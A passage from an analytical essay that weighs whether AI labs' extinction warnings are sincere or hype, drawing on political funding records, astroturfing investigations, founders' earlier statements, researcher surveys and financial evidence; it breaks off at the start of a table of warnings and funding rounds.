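It is less clear whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI. The company says it has given the network no money or other support, and that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. Obsolete reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set the network up, and that congressional staff treat its wishes as OpenAI's. The director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI disputed. The filings show only that Brockman and his wife paid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, a super PAC on the other side, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic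 CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### Build American AI's hired voices

The super PAC Leading the Future created Build American AI to campaign on issues, with plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. As a 501(c)(4), the new group did not have to name its donors. FEC records show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the time it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. FEC filings would show any further gifts from the super PAC, but not those from other donors.

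In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that Americans should fear China's progress in AI. One of the agencies, SM4, had invited Lorenz to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a critic of Build American AI, reproduces much of the article. A sample script began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The campaign had concentrated on women who post about family and lifestyle to left-leaning audiences, and according to a briefing document it would now expand to political commentators and men.

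The evidence is strong because Lorenz received the offer directly, several other creators confirmed similar ones, and the group's own documents included the script. Two creators posted videos about the importance of American AI and labelled them as advertisements without naming the advertiser. When WIRED asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied.

The script is astroturfing because it has a hired speaker pretend to have just learned something that worries her. The two labelled videos are a milder case. Viewers could tell that someone had paid for them, but not that the money came from a group set up by an AI industry super PAC, which they would need to know to judge the message.

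The group also advertised for supporters and claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar a name. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions. The people on the list appear to be real, unlike the net neutrality commenters. But some may have misunderstood what they were joining, because the group said in one ad that "Congress must act now" but wrote a template letter asking legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations. Recruiting supporters through ads is ordinary campaigning, and Public First Action could do it too, but calling the result a grassroots movement exaggerates how much support existed before the ads.

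These campaigns are some evidence against the theory that the industry spreads fear of extinction to sell AI. The largest industry-funded network has paid for messages that praise American AI, warn about China and oppose people it calls doomers. If talk of extinction were good for every lab's business, OpenAI's president and investors would be funding a message against their own interests. We can infer little about Anthropic from their spending, because Anthropic has funded a different message.

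### Contractors, bots and tracking links

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports being unable to find any such person. An AI-text detector classed 69 per cent of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written. The site's public code is better evidence of automation than the detector result, since it included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and settings for an "AI interviewer".

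It was harder to show who was behind the site. The head of a Republican public relations firm had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to it. His firm listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* said this was "not a smoking gun", which is fair, since public relations firms have many clients and only about 15 per cent of the site's articles were about AI.

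Leading the Future's reply provided a stronger link. The network said that a contractor had apparently used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the contractor. It did not say what the contractor had used the platform for. Its position is close to that of the broadband companies in 2017, except that nobody has subpoenaed the emails in this case.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog behind the Acutus investigation, later linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle and predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months. If the link is right, the group was impersonating its opponents, which is worse than inventing supporters because it makes real people look dangerous. Obsolete, whose author is a critic of OpenAI, reports the link without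 giving the evidence for it.

Technical traces can sometimes serve as evidence in place of a contract. In January, Johnston (2026) reported in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similar wording suggested coordination but couldn't show that anyone had paid for the posts.

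Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, had better evidence about a larger set of posts. More than 80 influencers had shared links that passed through an intermediate web address to the promoted article. The address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, and many of the final pages had tags naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. An archived copy of the firm's terms promised creators fees for tracked results such as clicks and sign-ups.

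The links make it likely that these influencers had a paid arrangement with Urban Legend, but they don't show who its clients were. Only one post disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI. There were probably several sponsors, because many of the promoted articles attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", which Brockman is unlikely to have paid for, and three took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

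Johnston also mentions, in a single sentence, an accusation that OpenAI secretly backed a children's safety coalition to lend credibility to its policies. Johnston gives no payment record and doesn't say what the coalition's members knew, so this mention can't support a finding of astroturfing.

### The safety side's money

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, but disclosed this only after Transformer asked about the law that stops government contractors from making political contributions. Journalists had widely assumed that the money would pay for election ads. Transformer argues that this mistake helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors thought a rich company was backing its election campaign. When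 Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, its announcement stated the restriction in the first paragraph.

The election money therefore came from someone else. By April, Public First Action had given its three super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Six people, including Anthropic's Jan Leike, had given to the super PACs directly and so appeared in FEC filings. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and the public can identify only a small part of the rest.

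At that point, Leading the Future's election money was easier to trace than that of Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency in AI. That may change, because Build American AI has started its own super PAC, Building the Future, and if the non-profit funds it, the filings will list only the non-profit. Public First Action runs its campaigns openly and nobody has shown that it invented supporters, so it counts as funded advocacy with mostly hidden donors.

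Safety groups also pay creators. ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube programme. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their output concerned AI's effects on society, which could include either job losses or extinction.

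The safety groups discussed these payments on the record, and the article describes no script like Build American AI's. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship and still told the newspaper that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the money evidently didn't buy his opinion. But someone who comes across one fellow's video on TikTok won't learn about the funding just because the fellowship was openly advertised. The article doesn't say how each video was labelled. If a creator took the money and didn't tell viewers, the video would not be independent, even if the sponsor was friendly and the cause was good.

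Philanthropists also pay for some of the journalism about this dispute. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include donors worried about AI risk. Its criticism of Public First Action is more convincing because it goes against the interests of people close to those funders. Its articles about Leading the Future need more careful checking, which readers can do because the figures come from FEC filings and ad libraries. A reader of Johnston's Acutus article complained in the comments that the site didn't say who funded it. The complaint is fair, since the site investigates other people's funding.

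Critics allege a far larger hidden operation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The headline of Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes this as a $1 billion plot. A later report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by a network around Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so that total is a poor measure of spending on AI. The narrower figure of $611 million covers gifts to candidates and dark money groups as well as AI-safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the Bull Moose Project has political ties of its own, sharing an address and financial connections with the Conservative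 Partnership Institute, to which Donald Trump gave $1 million.

Large grants prove that a movement has rich supporters, but to show astroturfing, Sacks would need evidence that people who seem independent were secretly taking the money. Some technology investors go further and say that China pays Americans to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this theory is spreading "despite a lack of evidence".

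### The cases compared

In the table, "strength of proof" refers to who paid and what they paid for, not to whether the message was true.

| Sponsor and campaign | Message | Could the audience see who paid? | Were the supporters real? | Strength of proof | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband industry: comments to the FCC | Repeal net neutrality | No | Mostly invented | Very strong: official investigation | Astroturfing |
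| Leading the Future: election ads | Vote for or against a candidate, usually with no mention of AI | Yes, by searching filings | The ads claimed none | Strong: FEC filings | Funded advocacy, concealed motive |
| Build American AI: influencer videos | America must beat China at AI | At best, that someone had paid | Real people, hired to speak | Strong: direct offer, script, several creators | Astroturfing where scripted; milder where labelled |
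| Build American AI: supporter list | Set one national AI standard | The group, but not its donors | Apparently real, commitment unknown | Strong: ad libraries | Funded advocacy with an inflated "grassroots" claim |
| Unknown, with a link to a Leading the Future contractor: Acutus | Often hostile to AI regulation and its supporters | No | Invented reporter | Strong on the automation, weak on who ordered the articles | Deceptive, sponsor unproven |
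| Unknown clients of Urban Legend: posts on X | Mostly pro-industry | Rarely | Real influencers, probably paid | Moderate: tracking links | Probably astroturfing |
| Public First Action: issue and election campaigns | Adopt AI safeguards | Anthropic, but few other donors | No sign of invented ones | Strong on Anthropic, weak on the rest | Funded advocacy, mostly hidden donors |
| ControlAI: sponsored videos | Superintelligent AI could kill everyone | The sponsor confirms it; labelling of each video unclear | Real creators | Strong: sponsor's own account | Funded advocacy if labelled |
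| Frame Fellowship and Future of Life Institute: creators | AI is changing or endangering society | The programmes are public; labelling of each video unclear | Real creators | Strong on the programmes, weak on individual videos | Funded advocacy if disclosed |

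## Past statements and surveys: who holds the worry and since when

Payment records can show that someone was paid to speak, but the heads of AI labs warn under their own names, and everyone knows where they work. Outsiders can still test their sincerity by comparing their current statements with what they said before they had companies, and with the views of people who have no company to promote.

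In his October 2026 essay, Alexander argues that lab leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they ran AI companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He therefore calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". The documents and surveys support a weaker version of each claim.

### Before the companies existed

Alexander's oldest document about Dario Amodei is a 62-page transcript of a meeting on 27 October 2013. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and two others met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expected superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless somebody first solved very hard problems. One of the two, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said he had called the meeting because the three of them kept complaining to each other about MIRI's strategy.

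In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Amodei mostly argues against the people giving the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then becomes powerful enough to cover the world in smiley faces. Amodei thought this machine would be very strange, because it would need a detailed understanding of people to produce smiles at all, and he asked why anyone would give it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood the machine. MIRI (2014) later published a summary in which Amodei calls this class of failure implausible.

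Amodei also suspected that many AIs flawed enough to be dangerous would be too flawed to work, but he accepted that a highly intelligent machine could in principle want nothing but paper clips. The transcript shows that he took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell, though it records early interest rather than a warning. The participants edited the transcript for publication, so it wasn't a private document.

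By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then still a non-profit. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why humanity could not be destroyed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. He called this a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to take seriously. He rejected MIRI's view that disaster was the default, and said things might most probably turn out fine. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. This was a real warning, though a mild one. He already had a small stake in it, since a safety researcher's job depends on other people believing that safety needs research.

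Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, warned earlier and more strongly. Shortly before starting the company, he suggested in an online comment that a parent organisation could fund several teams trying to build AGI while developing safety ideas in the background. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg guessed "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI and added that nobody had a good estimate.

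Legg already had a company in 2011, but he was answering emailed questions from a stranger, and he worried that too much alarm might set off an arms race between companies and governments. Someone trying to spread alarm would be unlikely to say that. Time reported much later that he liked to raise the dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted. His talks with DeepMind's future chief operating officer left her worried about her children.

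Elon Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a tweet recommending the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him as leaning towards national and perhaps international regulation. Musk already had stakes in AI start-ups, though they were tiny compared with Tesla and SpaceX, and he said he had invested to keep an eye on the field, as The Register's *UNCHAINING DEMONS which might DESTROY HUMANITY* (2014) noted.

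Worrying about AI also brought in very little money at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute was several times what the leading organisations spent in a year.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman opened his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him telling a conference that June that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. He also said he might spend $100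 billion on AI safety research if he were President Obama. Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had just invested in a company doing such research, so he already had some commercial interest in the subject.

Alexander is therefore right that the fear came before the companies, or at least before they had anything to sell. "Exact same warnings" is fair for Musk, roughly fair for Legg and Altman, and wrong for Amodei, who has become far more alarmed since 2013.

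### How the warnings changed

Altman's public warnings softened as OpenAI grew. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. When Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line about humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Altman talked about jobs. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later, but in an interview that November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction and specified only one drawback, disruption to the labour market. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

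Altman may say whatever helps OpenAI at the time, talking about extinction when he needed idealistic researchers and donors, and stopping when the company had investors to reassure and regulation to fear. He may also have changed his mind, since ChatGPT mostly did what its users wanted, which many people found reassuring. Public statements don't show which explanation is right. Either way, his record counts somewhat against the theory that talk of extinction sells AI, because people don't usually drop a sales pitch that is working. The softening did not last. Alexander notes that by October 2026, the warnings from both OpenAI and Anthropic had become more dire than before.

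Amodei moved in the other direction. He had doubts in 2013, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 25 per cent. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the extinction fears are exaggerated, explains such shifts in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He has watched people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before, so this can happen without anyone lying. Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he has declared loyalties of his own, as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

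The general direction of Amodei's statements fits Ng's account, but what Amodei said in a conversation in the summer of 2017 does not. According to the programmer Jeff Kaufman's notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought the danger depended on how AGI arrived. Researchers would probably have time to learn how to specify complicated goals if AGI took many new breakthroughs, but the risk would be "much higher" if it needed only extensions of existing methods and a great deal of scaling, meaning more computing power and larger models. The labs then made most of their progress by scaling, and Amodei helped lead that work at OpenAI. His later alarm therefore follows from the view he described in 2017, four years before he had a company.

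This doesn't rule out Ng's mechanism, since a person can have good reasons for becoming more worried and also enjoy the attention. But Amodei's statements haven't grown steadily more alarming, as they would if the mechanism worked like a simple ratchet. In October 2024 he published a long essay about how well AI might turn out, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer".

### Private words

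A speech to the Senate is meant to influence senators. An internal memo usually guides colleagues' work, so an executive who uses one to mislead his staff about the product may find them building or selling the wrong thing. A writer who doesn't expect outsiders to read the memo also has no reason to adjust it for them.

Tobacco is the standard example. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. For years, the companies' public statements had left room for argument about what they knew, until leaked documents and lawsuits largely settled the question.

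Kayser-Bril compares AI labs with cigarette companies, which called their product safe in public and dangerous in private. Supporting the comparison would require a document showing the opposite, in which an AI executive who publicly calls the product dangerous tells colleagues that the danger is nonsense but good for business.

The best-known private messages from OpenAI's founders became public through Musk's legal fight with the company, and they contain nothing like that. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The labs make the same argument in public today. The message is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musk's fear of AI was already famous and Altman wanted his support, so it may have been a pitch to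 him. Musk later alleged in court that Altman had exploited that fear.

The emails do show a gap between OpenAI's public image and private intentions about openness. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. This would have surprised outsiders who took the name "OpenAI" as a promise to publish its science. But the gap did not concern the dangers of AI, and Amodei openly told Wiblin the following year that the name referred to sharing the benefits of AI, not to open source.

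Reporting from inside OpenAI suggests that its leaders wanted different things, so it makes little sense to ask whether the company as a whole believed the warnings. Alexander quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley remembers Greg Brockman repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, but if it is accurate, Amodei was worried enough in private to hire someone to work on the problem, and Brockman was already more interested in competition, which is consistent with the campaign he and his wife now fund.

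Jacob Coxon claims that senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what critics suspect. In about 2023, a lab employee similarly told a journalist that in very private conversations the concern was usually genuine. Both are insiders reporting what other people said, which is stronger evidence than a press release but weaker than the private messages themselves.

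### Do people without a stake worry as much?

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2024, 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences answered the newest one. Most were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. More than half of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent risk that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

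With that wording, a respondent who expects humans to survive under the permanent control of machines would count as worried, as would one who expects everyone to die. The wording also sets no time limit, so it includes disasters centuries away.

In the previous round, in October 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers with questions nearly identical to those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each participant received one of three versions of the extinction question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent gave a probability above 10 per cent, depending on the version. Since wording alone moved the result by about ten points, the slightly higher figure from 2024 is weak evidence that worry grew between the two rounds.

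The result also depends on which average is quoted. On the 2023 version with no time limit, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The median is the middle answer, while a minority of very worried people can pull the mean up. A campaigner who says researchers see a one-in-six chance of catastrophe and a sceptic who says the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance are both quoting the survey correctly.

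The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. About 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 responded. If half of the respondents are worried and we assume nothing about everyone else, the share of all invited researchers who are worried could be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. The real error is probably much smaller than this range allows, but the survey would overstate worry if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

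A survey at a Harvard event shows how large such an effect can be. The organisers asked the audience almost the same question before the event, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to self-selection, since people who go to a talk about existential risk are already interested in it. Grace and colleagues avoided most of this bias by inviting people based on their publications.

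Their respondents may have the opposite weakness, since many of them have hardly studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a separate survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled at machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. If the same is true of the conference authors, they are more independent witnesses because they didn't simply absorb their worry from safety campaigners, but many of them were also guessing.

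These surveys show that serious concern is common among people who don't run AI companies, which is enough to make "the labs invented this" a bad explanation. They don't quite show that outsiders are *just as* worried as people at the companies, as Alexander claims. That would require asking both groups the same question. The typical researcher in 2023, at 5 per cent, was clearly less worried than Amodei, but the typical respondent in 2024 gave at least 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range.

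### Well-known experts on each side

Prominent individuals are less representative than survey respondents, but outsiders know more about their interests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gathered the estimates below from other lists.

| Person | Connection to AI companies | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dan Hendrycks | Directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | More than 80% |
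| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a safety non-profit | 46% |
| Elon Musk | Runs an AI company | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs an AI company | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Less than 0.01% |

The company heads who warn of catastrophe are in the middle of the list. The highest figures come from staff at safety non-profits, whose organisations would lose their purpose if the danger went away, and the lowest comes from a man who runs an AI company. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control. They can also vary with the occasion. Alexander, for example, quotes Hinton as saying 10 to 50 per cent.

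Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton resigned from Google to speak about AI's dangers, and Bengio also began campaigning. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, so Alexander's statement that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company is true only of Bengio. Hinton's resignation is still useful evidence of sincerity, because a former employee has much less to gain than a current one from making Google's products sound powerful.

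In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he has been interested in the subject for about a decade and "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Anyone could claim to want this, but Bengio had built his reputation on AI, and most people in his position would prefer to hear that their life's work is harmless. His alarm goes against that interest, although it has also brought him much public attention.

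LeCun knows the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio do, and he considers the fear baseless. His and Ng's skepticism is reason enough not to treat expert opinion as settled. Excluding everyone who runs an AI company would remove LeCun and Amodei and leave Hinton and Bengio, who are both worried.

### What OpenAI's staff believed in 2017

In 2017 OpenAI had about 55 employees, and Amodei told Wiblin that a large share of them thought in terms of eventually building AGI. He said a significant share were interested in safety work or at least supported it, though they disagreed about how to do it and how much was possible so early.

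So talk of AGI was common inside the company years before ChatGPT gave it a mass audience to impress. But the evidence is one employee's impression of his colleagues, and people who expect little of AI rarely apply to work at such a lab. People can also expect AGI without fearing it, and a researcher may support safety work without thinking extinction is likely.

### The companies that do not warn

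Most of the largest technology companies play down the risk of extinction from AI. If warning about it were good for business, more companies would do it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably earned more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

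In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI. Zuckerberg was afraid that legislators would think companies like Facebook were about to harm the world. He evidently thought in private that such warnings were bad for business.

Microsoft and Amazon have other products to sell and established reputations to protect, while a young lab with one product may gain more from seeming to control the future. The large companies' silence is therefore evidence against an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence on whether the warnings help OpenAI or Anthropic. They have not been entirely silent, either, since Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement.

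### How far Alexander's argument holds

Many of the people who warned early knew one another. MIRI described Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt as members of the effective altruism community. Legg won a $10,000 prize in the name of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. MIRI's director was running a reading group on a draft of *Superintelligence* in 2013, and Musk recommended the finished book the next year. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI's main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has since funded much of the field's safety research. Christiano, who appears on Alexander's list of former insiders, had done research with MIRI by 2013 and was one of the two members of Amodei's safety team at OpenAI.

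The shared origin of the worry matters a great deal in judging whether the warning is true. If twenty people took their worry from the same book and the same friends, a mistake in the book would mislead all twenty, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the argument they share. The shared origin matters much less in judging whether they mean it, because people often sincerely believe things they learned from friends. Someone looking for money in 2013 was also unlikely to choose a community whose leading organisations operated on $1 million a year.

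Alexander's history is good evidence that the founders didn't make up their fear to sell a product, but almost no evidence about how likely extinction is. If labs mostly attract founders who already fear AI, those founders would have worried early whether or not the danger is real. For evidence about that risk, he has to rely on outsiders such as Bengio and the surveyed researchers, and on former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity to speak freely.

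His history also doesn't show how the founders use their fear now. A founder who sincerely believed in 2015 that AI threatened humanity could have noticed by 2023 that saying so impressed senators, and by 2025 that investors were more impressed when he said less about it, without changing his mind about the danger. Altman's statements fit that description about as well as they fit a real change of opinion. Messages that lab executives wrote to each other in 2025 and 2026, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, would be much better evidence of present motives than a transcript from 2013.

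## Financial evidence: fundraising, valuations and warnings of danger

Whatever the founders' motives, the hype accusation implies that warning of extinction makes a lab worth more. This is hard to check against prices because labs warn very often and, until recently, investors priced them only a few times a year.

### Which way a warning should move the price

Besides advertising a lab's models and attracting staff, a warning may reassure customers who prefer a responsible supplier. But legislators may respond with strict rules, lawyers may quote the warning in court to show that the company knew of the danger, and some customers may choose a supplier they don't associate with catastrophe.

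A calculation with invented numbers shows how a warning could raise or lower a lab's value. Investors give the lab a 10 per cent chance of dominating its industry, in which case it will be worth $5 trillion, and otherwise expect it to be worth $0.5 trillion. They therefore value it at $950 billion. If a warning persuades them that the chance is 11 per cent, the lab gains $45 billion. If the same warning also makes a law that would cut the lab's value by a fifth five percentage points more likely, the lab loses about $10 billion, leaving a net gain of about $35 billion. But the whole gain depends on investors learning something new about the models. If they can already use the models themselves, the warning may only make the law more likely. Critics should therefore look hardest at warnings about models that outsiders can't try.

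The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) calls the supposed gain an "apocalypse premium", on the theory that a product able to end the world seems to have an unlimited market. The article appeared on a marketing site and does not measure the premium. It also repeats Newport's report that the more sober investors have privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. Both claims could be true if fear impresses venture capitalists and puts off corporate buyers, but then warnings would help a young lab and hurt a mature one.

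Labs can also promise a huge market without mentioning danger. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to list its shares (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

### Two models held back as dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full model, saying people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Headlines soon called the model too dangerous to release, but OpenAI had warned about misuse and had said nothing about GPT-2 causing extinction.

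Over the next nine months OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 while outside partners tested them. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the 6.72 for the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. By August two computer science graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution looks excessive in hindsight, but most precautions against unlikely harms look that way when the harm doesn't occur.

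OpenAI had no product to sell when it made the announcement. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped, but Microsoft could examine the technology itself before investing that much. The more lasting commercial result was the practice of selling access to a model over the internet while keeping the model on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI began doing this in 2020 with GPT-2's successor, partly, it said, to prevent misuse. The arrangement made it easier to cut off abusers and also let OpenAI charge for every use.

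Anthropic had much stronger evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

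The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-protected one. AISLE, a security company with its own AI products, gave small, cheap models the relevant passages of code, and they spotted some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Finding a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. AISLE's result makes Mythos look less unusual, but it does little to show that the warning is false.

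Anthropic's choice of companies for the Mythos launch doesn't show whether its motive was commercial. The launch introduced Mythos to some of the world's richest customers, who would have to pay once their free use ran out. But a lab that cared only about protecting the public would have gone to the same companies, because they maintain much of the software that needed repair.

Later sales don't suggest that customers bought because of fear. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But only a few organisations could use Mythos, and growth slowed in the third quarter, when the model was already famous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts that quarter's growth at 45 per cent, which was disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames the models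 that customers could buy, several of which people disliked, and an impressive competitor from OpenAI.

Amodei worked on both models, as a co-author of the GPT-2 paper and then as Anthropic's chief executive. A critic may think he learned a marketing technique in 2019 and used it again, while a defender may think he has worried about misuse for years.

### Warnings and funding rounds on one calendar

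Critics often point out that a warning came shortly before a lab raised money. The table lists some of the best-known statements with the financing closest to each in time.

| Date | Statement | Financing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 May 2023 | Lab leaders sign the extinction statement | Anthropic had announced $450 million a week earlier |
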